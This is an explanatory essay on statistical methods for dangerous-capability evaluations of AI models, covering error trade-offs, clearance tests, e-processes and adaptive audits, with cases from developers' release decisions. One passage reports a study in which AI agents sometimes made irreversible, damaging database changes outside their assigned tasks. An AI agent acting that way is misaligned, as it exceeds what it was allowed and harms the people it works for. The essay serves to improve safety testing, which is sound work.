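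## Should the bound be on false alarms or on missed capabilities?

Every correction for repeated looks or slices demands stronger evidence for an alarm, so each one also lets more real capabilities go unnoticed. The effect is large on a single slice of the cyber suite. Suppose the evaluators test a slice of 200 tasks once and keep the total false-alarm probability at 0.025 with a Bonferroni correction:

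| Tests in the family | Score needed for an alarm | Chance of a miss if the true rate is 25% | Chance of a miss if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 57% | 8% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 72% | 16% |
| 12 | 28.1% | 84% | 28% |

Holm's method and the graphs that pass on error win back some of this loss, but only after a first alarm.

### Why a miss may be the worse error

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects to strict corrections because it considers a false alarm less serious than a miss, which could mean overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes a framework for measuring *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift is calculated by dividing people's performance on a task with the model by their performance without it.

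It therefore asks researchers to choose the smallest ratio that would worry them, such as 5, and to recruit enough participants to detect it 95% of the time at the 5% significance level. Corrections for multiple tests should be lenient, since a strict one such as Bonferroni can hide a real risk. Researchers should report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. For the alarm on slice A in the single-look example, the evaluators would report the raw p-value of 0.0023 and the Holm-corrected value of 0.0069.

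Drug regulators think about side effects in a similar way. The European regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when researchers run them only to flag possible risks. A less absolute international guideline, published by the US regulator, the FDA, calls corrections appropriate when researchers test hypotheses about safety, but adds that a missed harm is usually the greater concern.

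Researchers use these flags to decide where to look more closely. Evaluators could likewise skip the correction when an alarm on a slice only leads to more testing, and apply it when the alarm determines whether a company releases the model.

Lenient corrections can't make up for a small sample, though. On the 200-task slice, dropping the correction for three tests raises the chance of detecting a true rate of 25% from 28% to 43%, so the evaluators would still miss it more than half the time. They would need about 750 tasks to meet the framework's standard of 95% power at the 5% level. With the whole suite of 400 tasks, they could reach 95% power only by accepting a false-alarm rate of about 24%.

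### What a false alarm costs

Astra's release illustrates the disruption an alarm can cause. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI considers this alarm correct, but a false alarm would cause the company and its users the same delays and disruption without making anyone safer.

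Safeguards can hinder scientists too. Anthropic (2026) says its broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 limit access to biology research capabilities that people could use for good or harm.

Frequent false alarms would also make correct ones less useful. With twelve slices and four uncorrected looks, a model exactly at the threshold sets off at least one false alarm about half the time. Staff who repeatedly investigate such alarms and find nothing are likely to start explaining them away, and may dismiss a correct one.

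*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a rule for weighing the two errors. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe, given the test results, are at most 1/L.

To apply this to the cyber suite, suppose that the model's true rate is either 20% or 25%, and that the evaluators consider these equally likely before testing. The best cutoff on 400 tasks then depends on L:

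| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Solved tasks needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 20% | Chance of a miss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-seventh | 97 | 2% | 35% |
| Equal | 90 | 12% | 11% |
| Ten times | 82 | 42% | 1.5% |

Under the usual limit of 0.025 on the probability of a false alarm, a model must solve 97 tasks to trigger an alarm. If the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before testing, this cutoff is best only for someone who thinks a false alarm is about seven times as bad as a miss, and few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would agree with that. The limit is easier to defend if dangerous models are rare, because when the odds before testing are seven to one against danger, 97 is also the best cutoff for someone who considers the two errors equally bad.

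Only more data can reduce both errors at once. About 900 tasks would keep the false-alarm rate at 2.5% and the chance of missing a model with a true success rate of 25% at 5%.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

Evaluators can also directly bound the more dangerous error, which is missing a capability. They start from the null hypothesis that the true rate is at or above the 20% threshold, and reject it only if the score is surprisingly low. This rejection is a *clearance*, and α limits the probability of clearing a model whose true rate is at or above the threshold.

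With 400 tasks and a level of 0.025 for each test, the evaluators would decide as follows:

| Tasks solved | Decision |
|---|---|
| 64 or fewer | Clearance |
| 65 to 96 | Neither |
| 97 or more | Alarm |

Evaluators can run the test for raising an alarm and the test for clearing a model on the same results without dividing α between them. Only one of the two errors is possible for any given model, a false alarm if it is below the threshold or a false clearance if it is above.

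When the test bounds false alarms, a small sample rarely produces an alarm, and a developer may be tempted to treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. After the reversal, a small sample rarely produces a clearance, so a developer who needs one has a reason to run more tasks.

The drawback is that the test will fail to clear many models whose true rate is below the threshold. With 400 tasks, it clears a model about 74% of the time if the true rate is 15%, but only about 16% of the time if the true rate is 18%. Raising that 16% to 80% would take about 3,100 tasks.

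The same reasoning applies to studies with human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks researchers to replace claims of "no significant difference" with *equivalence tests*, which show that an effect lies within limits chosen beforehand. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters. The paper's review of published studies includes a trial by Anthropic in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. The uplift ratio was 2.5 with Claude Opus 4, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. The Sonnet 4 result doesn't show that the model gave no help. To claim that its help was negligible, the researchers would have to show that the upper confidence limit was below a ratio they considered harmless.

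A bound on false clearances covers only sampling error. If poor prompts hold a model to a 15% success rate when it could reach 25%, the 400-task test will still clear it about three times in four. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a precaution against one version of this problem. The company counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that a model doesn't look less capable because it declined to answer.

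### How many clean trials show that a capability is absent?

For the most dangerous capabilities, evaluators may want to show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, treat this as a one-sided test with a reversed null hypothesis. They derive exact tests that don't rely on the normal approximation. If a model succeeds k times in n independent trials, the standard exact test rejects "the true rate is at least p₀" when

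$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i} (1-p_0)^{n-i} \le \alpha$$

With no successes, the left side is just (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so the number of trials must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

With a threshold of 1% and an error limit of 5%, evaluators need 299 trials without a success to conclude that a model's success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still fail this test about 26% of the time. If evaluators instead plan 473 trials and allow one success, the same model passes about 92% of the time.

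Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It uses the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two specific success rates after every trial. Suppose the evaluators compare 0.1% with 1%. A failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the evidence for that rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it divides the evidence by ten. If the evaluators clear the model when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of a false clearance is at most 1/20, or 5%, even though they look after every trial.

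Without any successes, the evidence reaches 20 after 332 trials. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has no successes in those trials about 72% of the time, which saves the evaluators 141 trials compared with the 473-trial plan. No sequential test could clear a model in fewer than 299 trials at these error limits, because a model at exactly 1% would too often fail every trial in a shorter run. The sequential test therefore saves trials only compared with fixed plans that tolerate some successes.

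Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. A short run of failures establishes little. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of Google's 13 harder cyber challenges. Counting one result per challenge, this shows at the 5% level only that its success rate on such challenges is below about 21%.

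Harmful behaviour that occurs only on some runs is also easy to miss. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) repeatedly gave AI agents tasks in simulated business systems and checked the databases for damage, meaning irreversible changes outside the task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no damage.

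Khurdi also tested models kept out of the development work and found a similar pattern in five combinations. The preregistered plan required at least eight, so Khurdi reported the result as underpowered, not as confirmation. Developers could label their negative capability results the same way.

### When clean results say almost nothing

Showing that a rate is below 1% is much easier than telling two very low rates apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a benchmark with 520 prompts, none of which produces a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would achieve this with a probability of 59%, and a model at 0.05% would do so with a probability of 77%. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, is

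$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. With the ratio here, someone who began with even odds between the two rates would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. But if the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be about 0.07, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate.

The worse a miss would be, the smaller the ratio has to be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and begins with even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. To favour half the suspected rate over the full rate by that much, the regulator would need 915 clean trials if the suspected rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

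For very rare harms, the paper recommends better elicitation instead of ever larger benchmarks. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Evaluators would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same evidence from a benchmark that compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. They can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on a model they know has the capability. But if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence.

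### One joint claim or twelve separate ones

Suppose a developer wants to clear a model on twelve capabilities, each with a threshold of 1%. Whether the developer needs to correct for multiple testing depends on what it wants to claim.

If the developer claims only that the model is below the threshold on all twelve capabilities, the tests need no correction. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Its null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold on at least one capability. The reasoning is the same as for an alarm that requires both slices of the cyber suite to cross their boundaries. The developer can make the joint claim falsely only by wrongly clearing a capability that is at or above the threshold, and that capability's own test already limits the probability of this to 5%. The developer therefore needs 299 clean trials for each capability, or 3,588 in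 total.

Separate claims do need a correction, for example when a developer removes the safeguards for whichever capabilities it clears, or announces that it has cleared nine of the twelve. If the true rate is exactly 1% on all twelve and the tests are independent, a developer running 299 trials for each would falsely clear at least one about 46% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 0.05/12, which requires 546 clean trials per capability, or 6,552 in total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide both Bonferroni and Simes corrections for this case.

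According to EMEA, the difference depends on whether researchers can choose the most favourable result. They have no such choice in a trial that must succeed on every main outcome, so the trial needs no correction. But the probability of missing a real benefit grows, and in the worst case it is the sum of the probabilities of missing it on each outcome.

For a capability evaluation, the price is that a safe model may fail to get its joint clearance:

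| True rate on every capability | One capability clean in 299 trials | One capability clean in 546 trials | All twelve clean in 299 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 95% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 6% | almost never |

A developer might want to relax the 5% level to make up for this. In draft guidance on trials with several outcomes, the FDA considered suggestions to relax the level to 6% or 7% for each required outcome. It generally rejected them because each outcome was there to establish an essential effect of the drug. For clearance, relaxing the level would raise the chance of overlooking a single dangerous capability. The developer would do better to run more trials and allow a few successes.

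Repeated looks need a correction for either kind of claim, because each look is another chance to clear the model by luck. Suppose evaluators clear a model if it has no successes in 299 trials. If it has one, they extend the test to 473 trials and clear the model if there are no more successes. Each rule has an error rate of at most 5% on its own, but together they clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% about 7.6% of the time. If the evaluators would also extend the test to 628 trials and allow two successes, the figure rises to about 9.3%.

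Alpha-spending works for clearance if the evaluators reverse the boundaries, so that a low enough score clears the model. With four looks at the 400-task suite and O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, they could clear a model that scores at or below 2.7% at the first look, 11.6% at the second, 14.6% at the third or 16.0% at the fourth. To claim that a model is clear on every slice, they need a separate set of boundaries for each slice, each at the full significance level.

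### Safeguards for models that developers can't clear

Some developers have begun to apply safeguards when they can't rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for an alarm. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. It therefore released the model under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard because it judged that this model had not improved enough to need the stricter one.

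Anthropic's policy at the time required the stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This rule reverses the null hypothesis but sets no error rate. When Anthropic explained the decision, it said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It expected the protections to add a moderate amount of computing and occasionally to affect legitimate questions.

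Similar safeguards have since spread to smaller models. In October 2026, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 as capable of substantially helping people with only basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI took a similar step in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. But according to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the model "hits 'high'", which presented a failure to rule out the capability as a detection of it. In March, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

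GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the pass marks on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI requires all three because it found that past severe incidents had each needed all three skills. Such a rule limits false alarms without a correction, but it makes missed capabilities more likely. If a model with High capability had a 90% chance of reaching each mark, and the results were independent, it would reach all three only 73% of the time.

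The rule also makes it easier to clear a model by mistake, because one low result out of three can be enough. A clearance would be safer if evaluators had to show that the model was really below the required level on at least one skill, and corrected for having three chances to show it. OpenAI's safety group, which also considered other evidence, had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not High because it lacked the necessary consistency. On the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, with three tries each, so the gap is about three tries out of 102, which could easily be luck.

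OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Luck in the choice of tasks can explain a score a few points above a threshold, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a working attack on a hardened system.

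## What can be used when looks and slices are chosen along the way?

When a slice starts to look dangerous, evaluators usually want to add tasks to it, check it again soon, or try a neighbouring slice they hadn't planned to test. Alpha-spending and closed testing allow little of this because their boundaries depend on a plan. Evaluators can make many of these choices as they go with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever they look or stop.

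### Betting against the threshold

An e-process works like a gambler's money. The evaluators start with one unit and, before each task, bet that the model will solve it, at odds that would be fair if its true success rate were 20%. If the true rate is 20% or lower, the money can't grow on average, so a large sum is evidence that the rate is higher.

Suppose the evaluators bet as if the true rate were 25%. Each result then multiplies their money by its probability at 25% divided by its probability at 20%:

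$$\text{solved: } \frac{0.25}{0.20} = 1.25 \qquad\qquad \text{not solved: } \frac{0.75}{0.80} = 0.9375$$

At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1, so the game is fair. At 15%, it is 0.984, so the evaluators lose about 1.6% per task on average.

They raise an alarm if the money ever reaches 1/α, which is 40 for α = 0.025. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm:

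$$P(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any } n) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose the evaluators stop playing as soon as they have 40. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so they finish with at most 1 on average. If they reach 40 with probability P, their average is at least 40P, because the money is never negative. So P is at most 1/40, or 0.025. This argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, their timing or the planned number of tasks.

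The model in the running example solved 26 of the first 100 tasks, 52 of 200, 75 of 300 and 99 of 400. The evaluators' money would be 2.8, 7.8, 9.2 and 14.4 at the four looks, so they would raise no alarm. But they could run another 100 tasks, and if the model solved 26 of them, the money would reach 40.1 and they would raise a valid alarm. An alpha-spending plan for 400 tasks would have no error left to spend on those extra tasks.

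Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain the method to trial statisticians in terms of a betting fraction λ. For a single success rate, with Xᵢ equal to 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \{1 + \lambda_i (X_i - 0.20)\}$$

Setting λ = 0.3125 gives the multipliers above. The evaluators can change λ after every task, as long as they choose each value before seeing the result it applies to.

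The bets must also be fair given everything the evaluators have already seen, and they aren't if evaluators bet separately on repeated tries at one task. In an extreme case, a model always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If evaluators try each task ten times, there is a 4% chance that the first two tasks are both solvable, which multiplies their money by 1.25²⁰, or about 87. That chance alone exceeds the limit of 2.5%. Evaluators should instead bet once per task, on the average of its ten tries. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a test of how models read price charts, gives the same advice for related charts and notes that shuffling the order doesn't make separate bets valid.

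The game stays fair even if the model changes, as long as every version is at or below the threshold. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) calls this stronger property "adaptive" anytime validity. When the model has changed, an alarm means only that at least one version was above 20%, as with pooled scores.

### What the flexibility costs

For the whole cyber suite, the two methods require these numbers of solved tasks for an alarm:

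| Tasks done | O'Brien-Fleming-type plan | E-process, betting on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 36 |
| 200 | 57 | 58 |
| 300 | 77 | 81 |
| 400 | 97 | 103 |
| 500 | No boundary | 125 |

If the true rate is 25%, the e-process raises an alarm within 400 tasks about half the time, even with a look after every task. The four-look plan does so at least 67% of the time. The e-process has less power because it reserves some of its error allowance for tasks that may never be run, so its actual false-alarm probability within 400 tasks is only about 1%.

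Frequent looks alone don't justify this drawback of the e-process. A spending function also allows a look after every task, and the plan for continuous monitoring requires 98 solved tasks at the end. The e-process is worth using when evaluators may go beyond the planned total, or may use the results to choose when to look and what to test.

Sokolova and Sokolov measured a similar loss in 50,000 simulated trials, with 200 patients per group, 20 looks, and response rates of 30% and 45%. A group sequential test detected the difference in 86.1% of the trials and an e-process in 72.3%. In 14.1% of the trials only the group sequential test rejected the null hypothesis, and in 0.2% only the e-process did. The gap was larger for small effects. With response rates of 30% and 40%, the group sequential test had 53% power and the e-process had 29%.

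Power also depends on the size of the bet. In the main simulation, it fell from 72% at the best betting fraction, 0.31, to 12% at 0.10 and 59% at 0.50. The false alarm rate stayed below 2.5% in every case, so a poorly chosen fraction wastes tasks but doesn't make alarms less trustworthy.

Evaluators can estimate the number of tasks they need by dividing ln 40, or 3.69, by the average growth per task in the logarithm of their money. If they bet on the correct rate, an alarm takes about 500 tasks when that rate is 25%, 131 when it is 30% and 17 when it is 50%. Planned tests are therefore most valuable for models just above the threshold, since the flexible method needs few extra tasks to detect a large jump in capability.

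### Closed tests from averages

The value of an e-process at any one time is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2025) uses this to build closed tests. The evaluators average the e-values of the hypotheses in each intersection and raise an alarm on a hypothesis only if every average that includes it reaches 40.

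Suppose the evaluators bet on 30% for each slice and 25% for the whole suite, and the model solves 58 of 200 tasks on A and 43 of 200 on B:

| Hypotheses averaged | E-value | At least 40? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.2 | Yes |
| F | 25.5 | No |
| B | 0.03 | No |
| A and F | 60.4 | Yes |
| A and B | 47.6 | Yes |
| B and F | 12.8 | No |
| A, B and F | 40.2 | Yes |

They raise an alarm on A alone. A Bonferroni correction would have required an e-value of 3 × 40 = 120 for A, because it does not use the evidence on F. The combined plan with alpha-spending would have raised an alarm on A with 54 solved tasks, so flexibility again reduces power. Hartog and Lei say that p-values can be much more powerful when the sample size is fixed and the statistical model is known.

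The proof of strong control is the same as for other closed tests, except that Ville's inequality limits the probability that the average for the true null hypotheses ever reaches 40. An alarm therefore remains valid even if the average later falls.

The evaluators must average values from the same moment, not each slice's highest value so far. A slice that once reached 40 would have justified an alarm on its own, but averaging these peaks can push the error rate above its limit. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, give an example with two hypotheses in which the rate rises to about 1.08 times the limit. Evaluators can make the peaks valid by shrinking them, for instance by replacing a peak E with √E − 1, but then a single hypothesis needs a peak of 1,681 to count as 40.

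With e-values, evaluators can also choose the significance level after seeing the evidence. Hartog and Lei prove that if a false alarm at level α counts as a loss of 1/α, the expected loss is at most 1, even if the results influenced the choice of α. With ordinary p-values and Holm's method, the expected loss can be infinite. A company using e-values could therefore respond mildly to an e-value of 20 and severely to one of 400, without choosing the level in advance.

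### Leaving a planned test midway

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two approaches at the start. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that closed tests based on e-values can reproduce those based on conditional error rates. Dividing a conditional error rate by α turns it into an e-value. In the earlier example, a model exactly at the threshold on slice A had a 39% chance of crossing the final boundary after reaching a Z of 2.50 at the interim look. This gives an e-value of 0.39/0.025, or about 15.6.

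If the evaluators then have to abandon the plan, they can start betting with 15.6 instead of 1 and raise an alarm at 40. The probability of a false alarm is at most 15.6/40, which is the 39% that the original plan allowed. They keep the full power of the planned test unless they need to depart from it. For several slices, they would do the same for every intersection.

### Searching for a dangerous slice

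So far, the evaluators have known which slices they were testing. In a more open search, they might try exploit development, switch to browser attacks after a few failures, and then concentrate on one type of browser flaw. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test for searches of this kind. Their application is reliability, so they look for a *failure mode*, a sufficiently large group of cases on which a system's accuracy falls below a threshold. They test two opposed null hypotheses:

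- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will reach groups below the threshold and stay on such groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The auditor tests the null hypothesis that the model has no failure mode by betting that its answers will be wrong. Before each case, the auditor can use earlier results to choose any group, then draws a case from it at random. If the null hypothesis is true, every such bet is fair or unfavourable to the auditor.

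But early bets on the wrong groups lose money. In the cyber example, betting on 30% through ten unsolved tasks would reduce the evaluators' money from 1 to 0.26. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried versions that divide the initial money among many possible starting times, so that some is left when the search finds something. Other versions use earlier results to set the failure rate to bet on.

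The auditor's null is harder to test. Suppose the budget is 40 cases and the first 30 show nothing wrong. The search might find a failure mode at case 35 or never find one, and the first 30 results could look exactly the same either way. A test that declares the audit passed at case 30 must do so equally often in both situations. Passing the audit would be an error if a failure mode appeared at case 35, so with a 5% error limit, the test can pass even a good system at case 30 at most 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better before the budget is reached, and they start testing the auditor's null only then.

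As with alarms and clearances, the two tests need no correction for each other. Their nulls can't both be true, because the auditor can't find a failure mode that doesn't exist.

### What the audits found

In their main simulation, Zhou and colleagues generated a model's right and wrong answers to the 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The accuracy threshold was 85%, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of the questions, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. In the three faulty versions, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, depending on the question's level. In the sound version, it was 92–96%.

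Each method was run 100 times per setting. The most powerful adaptive method divided its starting money and used learned bets. An auditor who knew the weak area from the start could detect the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who fixed their sampling in advance often missed it and passed the faulty system. A pass is mathematically correct for those audits, but it is easy to mistake for proof of reliability. Budgets of 10, 40 and 70 questions gave similar results.

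No method reported a failure mode in the sound version. With 100 runs, this shows only that the false-alarm rate in that version was probably below 3%. A chemistry accuracy of 92–96% is also not a borderline case. The proof is stronger evidence than the simulation that the method controls false alarms. The simulation mainly shows how much the quality of the search matters.

They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 answers. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 repeated audits of up to 400 answers each, the same adaptive method again had the highest power, except for an auditor who already knew the weak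 categories. The method concentrated on those categories without having them specified in advance. Because the system had real failure modes, this experiment does not test for false alarms.

### From failure modes to dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can look for a slice with a success rate above the danger threshold instead of a group with accuracy below the threshold, and bet on successes instead of failures. The mathematics doesn't change, but applying it to capability testing relies on several assumptions.

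Evaluators must be able to draw new tasks at random from whichever slice they choose. If they select tasks that look easy, the model may solve more than 20% of them even if its success rate on the whole slice is lower. If they or another model write the tasks during the search, the alarm applies to the kinds of tasks they write. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about generated test cases.

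The minimum slice size also matters. In the clinical notes, one category made up only 3.6% of the answers, so a failure mode had to span more than one category. A dangerous cyber skill could be just as narrow, and its share of a test suite is a poor guide to how much harm it could cause. Evaluators can set a lower minimum, but the search must then cover more slices.

An alarm also doesn't identify the dangerous slice. It rejects the hypothesis that every slice is at or below 20%, based on the money won from bets across the whole search. The evaluators can identify a slice by testing it again on new tasks.

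Passing the audit is much weaker than clearance. Once the budget is reached, evaluators who bet on a 10% success rate would need only 32 unsolved tasks in a row to pass the model at an error limit of 0.025. This would show that their search had not settled on dangerous slices, but they might have missed one, or tested one briefly and moved on. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies no failure mode exists only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the search is certain to end up on a failure mode when there is one. Poor elicitation can also hide a capability in a capability evaluation, whereas in an audit of a medical system, a failure caused by a bad prompt still counts as a failure.

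### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some evaluators stop testing when they have measured a success rate precisely, whether or not it is above a threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each success rate is before testing, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. By default, optstop calculates the range that contains the success rate with 97% posterior probability. It stops testing when this range is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking.

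Pilditch tested the optstop package in nine settings, covering three types of score and three levels of performance. Each had about 200 items with ten tries per item. With a target width of five percentage points, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and between 59% and 84% for pass/fail scores. The shortened runs changed the average score by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 points at most.

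Much of this saving comes from repeating items less often. The interval is for the average over the benchmark's own items, so its width doesn't include the chance variation from drawing easy or hard ones. With one try per task and a true rate near 20%, an ordinary 97% interval would need about 1,200 different tasks to be that narrow.

The package requires a narrower range when a model almost never succeeds, because a few successes could reveal an important capability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the range's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the range must be narrower than one point. Pilditch examined this rule in a separate analysis, but none of the nine settings triggered it because the lowest success rate was about 5%. The rule doesn't apply to a model with an estimated rate of 2%, although that rate could already be dangerous for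 some capabilities.

Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions are valid under any stopping rule, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the observed results. Pilditch acknowledges an exception for single items, whose prior changes with the data, but the argument applies to the estimates for whole groups.

The argument is correct, but alpha-spending bounds a different kind of error. Suppose evaluators raise an alarm whenever the posterior probability of a rate above 20% exceeds 97.5%. If the true rates of the models they test follow the prior, at most 2.5% of these alarms are false on average, however often the evaluators look. But this doesn't limit how often a particular model at exactly 20% sets off an alarm. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the posterior probability passes 97.5% at nearly the same scores that trigger an uncorrected test. Four looks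 at such a model therefore give a false-alarm rate of about 6%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is eventually certain.

In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 looks, this kind of rule had a false-alarm rate of 13.5%. To bring the rate below 2.5%, they had to raise the required posterior probability to about 99.8%. The rule then had 68.8% power, slightly less than the e-process.

Optstop distorts the results less than such a rule because it stops based on the width of the range, not on whether the score has crossed a threshold, so a run of lucky successes affects when it stops only indirectly. Its ranges can still be wrong more often than their labels suggest. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges labelled 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. If the ranges were equally likely to miss too high or too low, evaluators who raised an alarm when the whole range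 was above 20% could raise a false alarm about 10% of the time for a model whose true rate was 20%, instead of the 3% implied by the label.

Evaluators can stop at a target interval width and keep an error guarantee by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true success rate with probability at least 1 − α. They run a separate betting game against each possible rate and keep the rates for which the bettor's money has not reached 1/α times the starting stake. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes in this way to stop an evaluation at a target precision, and it uses another model's predicted scores to reduce the number of samples.

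Hsu and Shekhar also let past results influence which question comes next. To keep the bets fair, they set each question's chance of selection before each draw and give more weight to surprising results on questions that were unlikely to be selected. If some questions have a very small chance of selection, these weights can be very large, so the bets must be small and the intervals shrink slowly.

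### Watching for a change

Evaluators who monitor a model through years of updates may be willing to accept an occasional false alarm if they detect a real jump quickly. *Change detection* limits how often false alarms occur instead of the probability of ever having one. The Shiryaev–Roberts method, from the 1960s, does this by adding a new stake of 1 before every task. If Lₙ is the multiplier for task n, the total is

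$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,L_n$$

The latest stakes have lost little money on earlier, weaker versions of the model, so the total can grow quickly after a jump. The evaluators raise an alarm when the total reaches a set value, such as 4,000. They pay in 1 per task, and the game is fair while the true rate is 20%, so the average total at the alarm equals the average number of tasks run by then. That total is at least 4,000, so a false alarm takes at least 4,000 tasks on average, or ten rounds of 400.

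Because many stakes grow together, evaluators who bet on a rate of 30% would detect a jump to that rate after roughly 150 tasks on average. But if a model stays at exactly 20%, the chance of a false alarm is nearly 10% in a round of 400 tasks, and a false alarm is certain if monitoring never ends.

Zhou and colleagues' version keeps the usual limit by dividing one stake among the starting times. Suppose the evaluators expect ten checkpoints and reserve a tenth of their money for a game that begins at each one. If the seventh checkpoint jumps to 30%, its stake must grow 400-fold to reach 40, which takes about 213 tasks instead of 131. But the chance of any false alarm over all ten checkpoints stays at or below 2.5%, and the evaluators avoid the long delay that pooling every checkpoint's results could cause.

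### Limiting the share of false alarms

A team that uses alarms only to choose what to investigate may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Tavyrikov and colleagues describe a method called e-BH. With K hypotheses and a limit of α on this rate, it raises alarms on the k largest e-values if each is at least K/(αk). With twelve slices and a limit of 10%, a single alarm needs an e-value of 120, but four alarms need only 30 each. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) improves on e-BH by averaging e-values over every intersection, as in the closed tests above. Both methods work for any dependence between the slices, but they require a fixed set of hypotheses.

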